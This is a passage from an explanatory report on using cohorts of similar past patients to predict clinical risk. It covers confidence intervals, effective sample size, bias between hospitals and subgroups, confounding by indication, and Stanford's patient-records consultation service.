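Stating in advance what would refute the hypotheses is a strength, and the first hypothesis would test the statistical half of Cai and colleagues' claim about small groups. But the proposed test is flawed because it counts only past patients whose similarity to the new patient exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, it would count none of a thousand exact doubles of Mrs. Novak, because each scores only 0.58. Patients who fall between cohorts would appear to have little support, even if many past patients were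 like them. Their outcomes may also be harder to predict, so the results could appear to support the hypothesis for reasons unrelated to the number of similar patients.

The second hypothesis also has a problem, which a research group would have to correct before testing it. The printed formula for choosing near misses subtracts the difference in outcomes, so it would favour cohorts with the same outcomes as the patient's own, the opposite of what Zheng describes.

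The last hypothesis comes closest to the question of credibility. Zheng suggests a randomised study in which clinicians from fields such as cardiology and kidney medicine see identical cases and predictions, with or without a cohort. The study would show whether clinicians find 2,000 patients more convincing than 20 only if the researchers also varied the cohort's size. The conditions for refuting the hypothesis are also too hard to meet. It could survive even if cohorts made clinicians more confident without improving their decisions, which might be worse for patients than no effect at all.

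## How many patients a cohort needs

CohortNet's filter discards patterns that few patients share, but Cai and colleagues give no cut-off when they describe it. A sensible cut-off depends on how precise the death rate has to be, because chance can change the rate a lot in a small cohort. If ten patients each have a 25% risk of dying, there is a 22% chance that four or more of them will die.

### The range around a death rate

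A 95% confidence interval is a range of underlying rates that fit the observed count. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 randomly drawn cohorts. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, but it works badly for small groups. If none of ten patients died, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, which would mean that similar patients have no risk of dying.

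The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It includes every underlying rate r that lies close enough to the observed rate p, and it calculates the standard error from r instead of p:

|p − r| ≤ z √[ r(1 − r)/n ]

Here n is the number of patients and z is 1.96. Solving for r gives the two ends of the interval:

( p + z²/2n ± z √[ p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ] ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

If none of ten patients die, the interval is 0% to 28%. The table shows an invented cohort of ten patients and two of CohortNet's cohorts.

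| Cohort | Deaths | Patients | Death rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 4 | 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| C#01 | 46 | 125 | 36.8% | 29% to 46% |
| C#02 | about 641 | 2,188 | 29.3% | 27% to 31% |

From the ten patients, a doctor can conclude only that the group's risk is probably above the average of about 11%. It could be as low as one in six or as high as two in three. The risk in C#01 is clearly high, between about two and a half and four times the average. But the data do not firmly show that C#01 is worse than C#02, because the interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 16 percentage points. The rate in C#02 is known to within two percentage points, and another hundred patients would hardly change the estimate.

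Even a very narrow interval describes only the group's average. Some members of C#02 may have had a 5% risk and others 80%.

Whether an interval is narrow enough depends on the decision. If a doctor would act on any risk above 15%, four deaths in ten patients may be enough, because the whole interval is above 15%. If the threshold were 35%, even the 125 patients in C#01 would be too few to show whether the risk is above it. To estimate a rate p to within w, a cohort needs roughly z²p(1 − p)/w² patients. For a rate of 15%, that is about 49 patients for a margin of 10 percentage points, 196 for 5 points and 1,225 for 2 points.

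The sample size in this calculation must be the number of patients, not the number of measurements. Cai and colleagues also list a "frequency" of 472 for C#01, apparently the number of time steps at which its pattern occurred. Using 472 as the sample size would narrow the interval to 33% to 41%, even though there would still be outcomes for only 125 patients.

### Closer matches, fewer patients

Adding features to a rule makes the patients who match it more like the current patient but leaves fewer of them. With seven states per feature, three features allow 343 patterns and four allow 2,401. If CohortNet's roughly 16,900 training patients were spread evenly across these patterns, with each patient counted once, each pattern would have about 49 patients with three features and seven with four. One death among seven patients gives an interval of 3% to 51% for the death rate.

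Real patients are not spread evenly across patterns, and in CohortNet one patient can match several patterns over time, so common patterns have thousands of members. Rare patterns can have very few, but a doctor may most want help with a patient whose combination of readings is rare.

A statistical model can get more out of the same data because it also learns from patients who match only partly. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, propose a way to express this as a number of patients. They ask how many people with exactly the same features would give an estimate as precise as the model's:

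n* = p(1 − p) / Var(p)

Here p is the predicted risk and Var(p) is the square of its standard error. If a model gives Mrs. Novak a 15% risk with a standard error of 5 points, n* is 0.1275/0.0025, or 51. Her prediction is as precise as a count of outcomes in 51 patients just like her.

For a regression model, the harmonic mean of n* (an average that gives small values more weight) equals the number of training patients divided by the number of parameters. Counting deaths separately in 343 patterns amounts to fitting 343 parameters, so 16,900 patients again give an average of 49. A regression with one straight-line effect for each of the three features has four parameters, so its average is 4,225. The regression gets this precision by assuming, as the cohort count does not, that the effects are straight lines and add together. If fast breathing is far more dangerous when blood pressure is also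 low, the regression's predictions can be wrong despite their precision.

Thomassen and colleagues illustrate the measure with 1,214 heart attack patients, of whom only 28 arrived in shock. In a model based on age and shock, n* for those 28 ranged from 22 to 56. Leaving shock out would make predictions for these patients more precise but less accurate, because shock strongly predicts death. Larger studies reduce the problem, but even in a model with 15 predictors and 23,034 patients, 16 patients had an n* below 30. If a screen shows only the size of the whole study, a doctor could therefore have far too much confidence in a prediction for an unusual patient.

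### One patient, many groups

Patient A belongs to cohorts with death rates of 36.8%, 29.3%, 16.0% and 12.1%. Each rate is correct for its cohort, but none is Patient A's own risk. Every patient belongs to many groups with different rates, and there is no rule for choosing the right one. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

Several groups may fit the usual advice, which is to use the narrowest group that still has enough patients. Suppose 20% of 2,000 past patients with Mrs. Novak's respiratory rate and BUN deteriorated, compared with 8% of 2,000 who shared her respiratory rate and, like her, had never smoked. Both rates are precise, so chance does not explain the difference. Patients who meet all three conditions would match her more closely, but there might be only 12 of them, too few for a precise rate, and their rate cannot be worked out from those of the two larger groups.

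A prediction model has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, point out that a model's estimate is the risk among patients with the same predictor values. Choosing different predictors changes that group of patients and therefore the risk, so they conclude that truly individual risks do not exist.

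Some groups are still more useful than others. Developers can test which rules for choosing a group give accurate predictions for new patients, and they can choose the rule before anyone sees the outcomes. Otherwise, they could search through many correct counts for one that supports the model's score.

### Why the most striking cohort exaggerates

Searching many cohorts for extreme death rates can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Suppose a computer forms 1,000 separate cohorts of 50 patients, each with an underlying risk of death of 11%. The average cohort will have five or six deaths, but there is a 91% chance that at least one will have 13 or more, a rate of at least 26%. The Wilson interval for 13 deaths in 50 patients is 16% to 40%, which excludes the true rate. The interval is valid only when the cohort is chosen in advance, rather than for its extreme rate.

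Small cohorts are especially likely to be picked out in this way. With an underlying risk of 11%, about 18 of every 1,000 cohorts of ten patients would have four or more deaths by chance. But in C#01, 46 patients died, compared with about 14 expected at average risk. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a large excess, even if the software searched 200,000 cohorts, but the true rate may still be somewhat lower than 36.8%.

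One remedy is to test the rule on held-out patients, who weren't used to choose it. In the example with 1,000 equal cohorts, the worst cohort's death rate would probably fall back to about 11%. But a test set may contain too few matching patients to judge a single cohort. CohortNet's test set for MIMIC-III has about 2,100 admissions, of which perhaps 16 would match C#01. Six deaths among those 16 would give an interval of 18% to 61% for the death rate. Researchers could instead test many cohorts together, by checking whether those with high death rates in training also have high rates in the held-out patients. They could also use data from another hospital.

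Another remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each cohort's rate towards a base rate as if the cohort had some extra, average patients:

Adjusted rate = (deaths + m × base rate) / (patients + m)

The weight m is the number of extra patients. With a base rate of 13% and a weight of 20, four deaths in ten patients become

(4 + 20 × 0.13) / (10 + 20) = 6.6/30 = 22%

The same settings would lower C#01's rate from 36.8% to about 34% and hardly change C#02's, because shrinkage has a larger effect when there is less evidence.

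The weight should depend on how much the cohorts' underlying rates differ. A weight of 20 is suitable if those rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points around the 13%. It would be far too small for the 1,000 equal cohorts, because the estimate for the worst one would still be 22%. Analysts can estimate the weight by comparing the spread of the observed rates with the spread that chance alone would produce.

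The analyst must also choose the base rate. If four of ten patients died, shrinking that death rate towards 1.3% instead of 13% gives an estimated risk of 14%, so the estimate still depends on the choice of reference class. Shrinkage can also hide a small group that truly is at high risk, although a well-chosen weight reduces the average error across many cohorts.

### How much a single prediction can vary

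A patient's predicted risk also depends on which patients were used to develop the model. Researchers can measure this with bootstrapping. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing patients to appear more than once, and fit the model again. They repeat this many times and look at how much each patient's estimate changes. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) did this for deaths after a heart attack in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*. In a model developed from 500 patients, one person had an estimated risk of 24%, with an interval of about 8% to 58%. Intervals were much narrower for a model developed from all 40,830 patients.

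Models with similar AUROCs can also disagree about a patient, even when they are trained on the same data. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, applied five methods to 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. The AUROCs were all between 0.81 and 0.84, but one patient's estimated risk was 36% with logistic regression, 37% with a neural network and 3% with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). The random forest was badly calibrated, which explains part of the disagreement. Another patient's estimated risk was 1.1% with ordinary logistic regression and 2.8% with a slightly different version, on either side of the 2% threshold that doctors commonly use for this diagnosis.

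Even the random numbers that start a neural network's training affect its risk estimates. In a simulation reported in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained models 100 times on samples of 500 patients. For people with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of estimates spanned 26 percentage points for logistic regression and 49 for the larger of two neural networks. When the researchers kept the training data fixed and changed only the random numbers, the network's estimates still spanned about 14 points, while standard logistic regression's estimates did not change. In this example, the random numbers had less than a third of the effect of new data, although Miller and Blume describe the two sources of variation as comparable for neural networks.

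Adding patients to a cohort removes only part of the variation in a patient's estimated risk. Barreñada and colleagues tested 594 ways of building a model for ovarian cancer, each on 100 random training samples, and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients. With one fixed method, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned an average of 22 percentage points when the training samples had 400 patients and only 4 when they had 10,000. When the method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital supplying the data also varied, the average span was 39 points even with 10,000 patients, although the average AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93. The largest training samples were synthetic. Spans would probably be smaller for a rare outcome, since 37% of the tumours in this study were malignant.

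The interval around a cohort's rate also covers only the error that shrinks as patients are added. It leaves out error from the choice of rule and from differences between hospitals. But a cohort with a fixed rule has the advantage that its count of 96 in 640 stays the same if the hospital retrains the model, which may change Mrs. Novak's score.

### Guidance on sample size

Published guidance mostly covers how many patients are needed to develop a model, and earlier versions aimed at good performance on average. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, show how much more data precise individual predictions can require. In their example, a model uses three yes-or-no predictors to estimate the risk of foot ulcers in people with diabetes. The earlier criteria require at least 453 patients. With 453, people with all three risk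 factors would have an estimated risk of 49%, with an interval of 28% to 70%. Making everyone's interval no wider than 10 percentage points would take 9,126 patients.

Riley and colleagues accept a smaller cohort when more precise risk estimates would not change the treatment decision. If doctors offer preventive treatment at a risk of 6% or more, every value in an interval of 28% to 70% leads to treatment, and 453 patients may be enough. With a threshold of 20%, they suggest about 1,224. They also recommend checking interval widths separately for each patient group. For a kidney injury model developed from 795 intensive care patients, they expected intervals to average 13 percentage points wide for White patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients.

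A sample can be large enough on average and still produce a poor model by chance. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) therefore aims for an 80% probability of acceptable performance, which requires substantially more patients than current calculations when there are fewer than about ten predictors. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to extend sample size calculations to any modelling method, including machine learning.

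Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model could give no prediction for a patient when the effective sample size is below ten. This minimum is very low, because even ten exact matches with four deaths leave a range of 17% to 69% for the risk of death. It could screen out the least precise predictions, but it would not make the remaining ones precise.

### What the display should show

There is little direct evidence on how clinicians read intervals around a cohort's rate. The Danish psychologists interpreted plots of uncertainty sensibly, but those plots showed variation in a network's output, not the effect of having few patients. Thomassen and colleagues cite studies in which confidence intervals had little effect on how patients perceived their risk and sometimes made them more worried. They suggest saying that a number is "effectively based on 55 patients like you", but have not tested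 whether this helps.

In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley and colleagues report that the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their predictions were. But they advise against giving every patient this information by default, because some will not want it or benefit from it. There is a stronger case for showing it to clinicians, because a doctor who sees only "40%" cannot tell whether it comes from ten patients or 10,000.

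A cohort display should therefore give the number of patients, the number of events, the uncertainty interval and the rule for including patients. For Mrs. Novak, it could read: "Of 640 past patients with respiratory rate above 24, BUN above 30 and systolic pressure below 105, 96 deteriorated within a day (15%; 95% interval 12% to 18%)." If the software also shrinks the rate, it should label the adjusted figure, because a doctor who saw "4 of 10 patients died" beside an unexplained 22% would reasonably suspect a mistake.

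## Whether the cohort represents the patient being treated

The 95% interval for Mrs. Novak's cohort, 12% to 18%, accounts only for chance. Suppose the 640 patients came from a hospital that admits healthier people than hers does. The rate would be too low for her, and collecting 64,000 patients from the same hospital would narrow the interval to 14.7% to 15.3% without correcting the error. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) describes differences in place, period, data collection methods, disease severity and length of follow-up between new patients and those used to build a model. The same differences can make a cohort's outcome rate wrong for the patient being treated.

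### Other hospitals and other years

If "deterioration" includes a move to intensive care, the rate depends partly on whether a bed is free. A hospital with many beds may move patients like Mrs. Novak early, while one with few keeps them on the ward, so identical patients would produce different rates. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* describes models that predict which children will need intensive care. These models did very well on data from many hospitals but much worse at a single hospital, where models built by the same method from local data did well. The researchers suspect that bed numbers, staffing and local care rules explain the difference.

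Even a readable rule can select different kinds of patients in different hospitals. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared intensive care patients in Dresden with those in MIMIC-IV. Average blood urea nitrogen (BUN) was 26 in one dataset and 41 in the other, yet average creatinine was lower where BUN was higher. This may be because a laboratory reported urea instead, which gives a number about twice as large for the same blood. If so, the rule "BUN above 30" would include many patients in that dataset whose kidneys were working normally.

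A cohort can also be out of date. Most ventilated Covid-19 patients in the spring of 2020 never received dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces deaths in such patients. Their death rate is correct for that period but too high as an estimate for a patient who gets the drug today.

### What the record leaves out

Hospitals keep less complete records for some groups of patients than for others. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review, describes an asthma model that made more errors for the poorest quarter of children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of them, compared with 24% of better-off children. A child whose earlier attacks are missing from the record looks like a child with mild asthma, and would be placed in a cohort with a low rate of bad outcomes.

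Measurements can be wrong as well as missing. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) note in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* that pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. A cohort defined by "oxygen saturation below 92%" would therefore leave out some dark-skinned patients whose true saturation is below 92%.

Other values are missing because a doctor saw no need for the test. Suppose half of all patients with a lactate above 2, measured or not, look ill, and 30% of them die. The other half look well, and 6% of them die. If doctors test everyone, the cohort "lactate above 2" has a death rate of 18%. If they test everyone who looks ill but only one in ten of those who look well, the rate is 28%. That is almost five times too high for a patient who looks well and was tested as part of a routine panel. In Bohlen and colleagues'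 data, lactate was missing for 40% of patients at one hospital and 0.3% at the other, so the same rule would describe quite different groups.

The decision to order a test is itself informative. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites results from about 42.9 million hospitalisations, in which models using only administrative data and staff activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record. Much of what a model appears to predict may therefore be what staff have already noticed.

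Information about when and how often staff take measurements does not always improve predictions at other hospitals. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) trained models with and without this information on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. For later patients at the same hospital, the added features raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876. For 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals, they gave no clear benefit (0.819 without them and 0.818 with them). When Pike trained models on the multi-hospital data instead, the features helped in Boston too, so training on varied practices may solve part of the problem. CohortNet is vulnerable to this problem because it gives patients without a measurement their own state, and the meaning of a state such as "lactate not measured" depends on whether doctors order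 the test selectively or for everyone.

Hospital records can miss deaths that occur after patients leave. A man with pneumonia and advanced cancer who moves to a hospice on day four and dies on day six counts as a survivor if the hospital records only deaths on its own wards. If 40 of 200 such patients died in hospital and another 30 died within a week of moving to a hospice, the cohort would show a death rate of 20% instead of 35%. The mortality model in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out deaths after discharge.

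Researchers also exclude some patients deliberately. Pike left out intensive care stays shorter than 48 hours, which makes sense for a prediction made at 48 hours. But this excludes everyone who died on the first day, so the death rate among the remaining patients should not be shown as the risk for someone who has just arrived.

### A precise rate that is wrong for a minority

Suppose a cohort has 10,000 patients, of whom 5% belong to an ethnic minority.

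| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,050 | 10.5% | 9.9% to 11.1% |
| Majority | 9,500 | 950 | 10.0% | 9.4% to 10.6% |
| Minority | 500 | 100 | 20.0% | 17% to 24% |

A doctor who sees only the top row would underestimate a minority patient's risk by about half, and the narrow interval would make the mistake more convincing. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, the overall interval would be 10.3% to 10.7%, but it would be just as wrong for the minority.

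The bottom row shows the problem but not its cause. Minority patients might arrive later in their illness or receive worse care, so a hospital should investigate the difference rather than assume it is biological.

In a smaller cohort, a subgroup may have too few patients to estimate its risk precisely. If 5% of the 640 patients in Mrs. Novak's cohort belonged to the minority, there would be 32 of them. If six of those deteriorated, the rate would be 19%, with an interval of 9% to 35%, so the minority's risk could be the same as the overall 15% or more than twice as high.

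### How much accuracy changes between hospitals

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 tested the model at a hospital that had contributed no training data. In those tests, the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies.

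Even these tests covered a narrow range of patients. Of the 84 studies, 77 used data from the United States and 70 used MIMIC or eICU. Cai and colleagues tested CohortNet only within each of these datasets, so their results don't show whether a cohort found in Boston has the same death rate elsewhere.

Two patient cohorts can have similar summary statistics and still differ in ways that affect a model's accuracy. In Pike's samples from MIMIC (Boston) and eICU, the median age was 66 or 67 and between 12.3% and 13.8% of patients died, yet the Boston models were clearly less accurate in eICU. In Bohlen and colleagues' study, the ranges of the features overlapped by more than 90%, but the AUROC of mortality models fell by 6 to 11.5 points (on a scale of 100) when they were transferred between Dresden and Boston. The drop was smallest for logistic regression and largest for a neural network.

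*When Validation Fails* (2025) reports a more extreme case with a model that predicts blood pressure. When restricted to features defined identically in MIMIC-III and eICU, the model explained 21% of the variation in MIMIC-III, but on 1,060 eICU patients it did worse than predicting the average for everyone.

Predictions for a single patient can differ even more than these averages suggest. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) compared how models from two institutions scored the same patients hour by hour. The typical correlation between institutions was 0.54 in one group of patients and 0.59 in the other, versus about 0.9 between models from the same institution. For roughly one patient in eight, the correlation between institutions was negative, so one institution's models tended to show rising risk when the other's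 showed falling risk.

### Unequal errors between groups

A model can look accurate overall because its errors cancel out. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) uses synthetic records to re-examine a commercial score that helped choose patients for extra care. The score predicted cost instead of health, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. When the researchers converted the score into an expected number of health conditions, the average prediction was 1.35 and the true average was 1.36. But the score was wrong in every group of similar patients they examined, and it underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients. In two otherwise identical models, training to predict health instead of cost reduced this gap by 0.47.

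Models can also overestimate risk. The model in *Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool*, which predicts death in extremely premature babies, overestimated the risk for those with Black mothers. Its AUROC was 0.713 for these babies and 0.746 overall, a difference that could be due to chance. The mother's ethnicity was missing for 26% of the babies, so the comparison left many of them out. In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, the AUROC was 0.82 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients.

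Models can be similarly accurate across patient groups. *Clinical risk prediction models for worsening heart failure events and all-cause mortality* reports consistent results across racial and ethnic groups in a large, diverse population with kidney disease, although some subgroups had too few events for reliable calibration plots. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), however, average calibration error rose from 0.10 in the youngest patients to 0.17 in the oldest, with no clear difference by sex or ethnicity.

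The data are often not enough to tell whether the cohort represents the patient being treated. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) gives intervals for the accuracy of models that read heart ultrasound scans. The intervals were 21 percentage points wide for White patients and 67 to 100 points wide for other groups, and an interval of 100 points doesn't rule out any level of accuracy.

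### Why rare patients still get a match

A nearest-neighbour search returns the closest patients even when none of them is close. Suppose a woman who is eight months pregnant has pneumonia and a BUN of 18. A BUN of 18 is normal for most adults, but BUN usually falls well below that in late pregnancy, so hers may indicate kidney trouble. If the hospital's records include only three pregnant patients, a search for 100 neighbours will return at least 97 people who were not pregnant. The screen could still show "100 similar patients", as it would for Mrs. Novak.

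K-means has the same weakness, because it assigns every patient to the nearest centre, however far away. In CohortNet the problem affects single features, because the model assigns even a reading unlike any in the training data to the closest state. CohortNet also discards rare patterns, so an unusual patient may match only common cohorts such as C#04, which has 12,858 members. The doctor could then see a very large cohort because the software had found nothing more specific.

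A rule that anyone can read is safer in this respect. If a doctor searched the records for pregnant patients with pneumonia and a BUN above 15, the search would return few or no patients, and the doctor would know that the records could not help.

Zheng warns that rare patients may get small, mixed cohorts and overconfident predictions. Leaving the decision to the doctor when a cohort is too small would catch only some of these cases, because a large cohort can still consist of patients unlike the one being treated. For example, the pregnant woman's 100 neighbours would meet most minimum size requirements.

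### Describing who is in the data

Reporting standards can at least help clinicians see where a cohort differs from their patient. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study of a prediction model should report. They include the source and dates of the data, how representative the patients are, what treatment they received, how the researchers handled missing values, and how well the model performs in important subgroups. Alderman and colleagues present 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, a project that drew on more than 350 people from 58 countries. These include describing which groups are absent from a dataset and why, how the data changed over time, and whether some groups have more missing values than others.

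Both standards come from expert consensus, and neither publication tests whether better descriptions lead to better predictions. A developer could also describe an unsuitable dataset perfectly. Still, a short label such as "One hospital, 2014 to 2019; 32 minority patients; excludes deaths after discharge" would help Mrs. Novak's doctor more than another decimal place in the prediction.

### Withholding the cohort when it does not fit

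Software can check how much a patient differs from the patients in a model's data before it shows a prediction. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, tested such a check on 10,693 patients who had a heart valve replaced through a blood vessel or a small incision at five Dutch hospitals. They used data from four hospitals to build a model that predicts death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test set.

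The researchers measured distance with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs records less accurately for patients unlike those in its training data, so a large reconstruction error marks an unusual patient. The researchers set the limit at the 90th percentile of reconstruction error. Prediction error was markedly higher for patients above this limit at all five hospitals. They recommend flagging such patients and withholding their predictions if the model is left unchanged.

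Some of that increase may reflect sicker patients rather than worse predictions. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death and 0 for survival). A perfectly calibrated model that assigns every patient the same risk has a Brier score of about 0.03 when 3% of patients die and 0.09 when 10% die. Withholding predictions for patients outside the limit would also leave a substantial share of patients at three of the hospitals without one.

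The study did not test cohort displays, but a hospital could use the same check to show "no comparable patients" instead of an outcome rate. But the check would miss differences that the features do not capture. Models did not stay accurate between Dresden and Boston despite an overlap of more than 90%.

### Local data and monitoring

To find such hidden differences, a hospital needs outcomes from its own patients. If a plain rule defines the cohort, the hospital can simply run the same count on local records. Bohlen and colleagues' results suggest that a fairly small local sample can be more useful than a large one from elsewhere. They compared models trained only on Dresden patients with models trained on the same patients plus 55,832 from MIMIC-IV. The Dresden-only models performed better once they were trained on about 500 patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for a moderately flexible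 model and 4,250 for gradient boosting.

Local work costs money, and small hospitals may not have enough patients for it. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes a Dutch tool that developers train separately on each hospital's data, and calls this process time-consuming and costly. Restricting Mrs. Novak's cohort to her own hospital would also make sampling error a problem again if only 40 of the 640 patients remained.

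A cohort that represents a hospital's patients now may not represent them later. Subasri and colleagues used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate monitoring of a mortality model. Their software compared the model's recent outputs with earlier ones, without waiting for patient outcomes. At one hospital, it detected a change when staff began ordering a different number of D-dimer tests, which help rule out blood clots. The model's AUROC fell by 0.11 for cancer patients and 0.16 for patients with digestive disease. A more sensitive version of another blood test, troponin, produced no detectable change.

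Retraining the model when the software raised an alarm improved its performance during the pandemic. The equivalent for a cohort would be to recount outcomes among recent patients and check whether the old rate still holds. Zheng expects monitoring by cohort to be more sensitive because a hospital-wide average can hide a decline in the model's performance that is confined to elderly patients with several illnesses.

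## Using similar patients' outcomes to choose a treatment

The outcome rate in a cohort can show Mrs. Novak's doctor how worried to be about her. Dividing the cohort by treatment, so that the screen reads "patients like this one do better on drug A", makes a different kind of claim from the prediction that "patients like this one often deteriorate". The prediction is right if future patients who fit the rule deteriorate about as often as past ones did, for whatever reason. The treatment claim compares what would happen to the same patients on drug A and on drug B, but each past patient received only one of them. Doctors can use records to estimate how those patients would have done on the other drug only under certain assumptions about why each drug was chosen.

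### How the better drug can look worse

Suppose a hospital has treated 240 patients for the same disease, half with each drug.

| Patients | Died on A | Died on B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 30 of 100 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| All | 31 of 120 (26%) | 18 of 120 (15%) |

Drug A has a lower death rate than drug B among both severe and mild patients, but a higher rate overall, because doctors gave A to most of the severe patients and B to most of the mild ones. This is confounding by indication, in which the reason for choosing a treatment, here severity, also affects the outcome. The overall death rates would therefore differ even if the drugs worked equally well.

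An analyst can remove the distortion by applying each drug's death rates for severe and mild cases to all 240 patients. We would expect 36 + 6 = 42 deaths (17.5%) if all 120 severe and 120 mild patients had taken A, and 48 + 12 = 60 deaths (25%) if they had all taken B.

This calculation is valid only if, within each severity group, the patients who took A resembled those who took B in everything else that affects survival. If doctors also avoided giving A to frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, A would look better than it is. Each severity group must also include patients on each drug. If no patient with mild disease had taken A, the records would contain no evidence about A in mild disease. Finally, everyone counted as taking "drug A" must have received much the same treatment. If some took high doses early and others took low doses late, their combined death rate might not apply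 to either treatment.

We can't tell from the table alone whether adjusting for severity is right. Suppose instead that the hospital assigned the drugs at random, and that "severe" describes the patients' condition two days later. Then 100 of 120 patients became severe on A and only 20 of 120 on B, so A probably made people worse. The bottom row is then the fair comparison, and the same numbers lead to the opposite conclusion.

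A larger database would not remove confounding by indication. With 240,000 patients in the same proportions, the overall rates would still be 26% and 15%.

### Ninety-eight children with lupus

In early 2010, doctors at Stanford tried to use their hospital's own records to choose a treatment for a 13-year-old girl with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era* (Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland, 2011) reports that her kidneys were leaking large amounts of protein, her pancreas was inflamed, and she had antiphospholipid antibodies, which can promote blood clots. Her doctors considered anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. Bleeding was a particular concern because she also needed a kidney biopsy (Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, 2011). The doctors found no relevant studies, and their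 colleagues did not reach a consensus.

Frankovich therefore searched the records of 98 children with lupus whom the hospital had treated between October 2004 and July 2009. Searching for keywords such as "thrombosis" and then manually checking the surrounding sentences took less than four hours. Ten of the children had developed clots.

| Risk factor | Children with the factor who had a clot | Published relative risk (95% interval) |
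|---|---|---|
| Heavy protein loss at any time | 8 of 36 (22%) | 7.8 (1.7 to 50) |
| Heavy protein loss for more than 60 days | 7 of 23 (30%) | 14.7 (3.3 to 96) |
| Pancreatitis | 5 of 8 (63%) | 11.8 (3.8 to 27) |
| Antiphospholipid antibodies | 6 of 51 (12%) | 1.0 (0.3 to 3.7) |

The girl received anticoagulants within 24 hours of admission. She had no clot and no complications from the drugs, though the doctors admit they "may never really know" whether they made the right decision.

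The intervals are very wide, and one of the published ratios is hard to reproduce. Seven of the 23 children with lasting protein loss had clots, compared with three of the other 75. Dividing those rates gives about 7.6, not the published 14.7, and Frankovich and colleagues do not explain how they calculated their figure. The antibodies, one of the original reasons for concern, showed no association with clots.

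The larger limitation is that these counts measure the risk of a clot, not the effect of anticoagulants. Frankovich and colleagues did not compare treated children with untreated ones or count bleeds, so they had to rely on other knowledge to conclude that the drug would help.

A doctor can reasonably use a cohort to estimate a patient's risk without treatment, and use trials to estimate how much treatment would reduce it. Suppose the girl's risk of a clot, estimated from the hospital's records, was 30%, and trials in other patients had shown that anticoagulants halve the risk. Treating 100 children like her would then prevent about 15 clots, which the doctor could weigh against the expected number of serious bleeds. The doctor would still have to assume that the drug works as well in children with lupus as it did in the trials.

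### The Green Button and the Stanford consultation service

In 2014, Longhurst and two Stanford colleagues proposed adding a "green button" to electronic record software. A doctor without good published evidence could press it to see what had happened to "patients like mine". *Disrupting Electronic Health Records Systems* (2015) still described the process as theoretical. The Stanford group built a search engine for it in 2016, according to a timeline from OHDSI (2019), a research network that works with health records. The group then put people between the doctor and the search engine. In *It is time to learn from patients like mine*, Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019) argue for a consultation service staffed by medical and data experts, which doctors would use much as they already consult specialists.

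The service opened in 2017, and the study of it ended in August 2019. Callahan, Gombar and colleagues (2021) describe its first 100 requests, from 53 clinicians, in *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service*. Each consultation had four steps:

1. A clinician emailed a question, and a doctor on the team helped to specify the patients, the treatment, the alternative, the outcome and the period of interest.
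2. A data specialist searched 3.1 million Stanford records or one of two insurance databases, which covered 124 million and 53 million people.
3. A data scientist analysed the results and helped write a report.
4. The team explained the report to the clinician in person.

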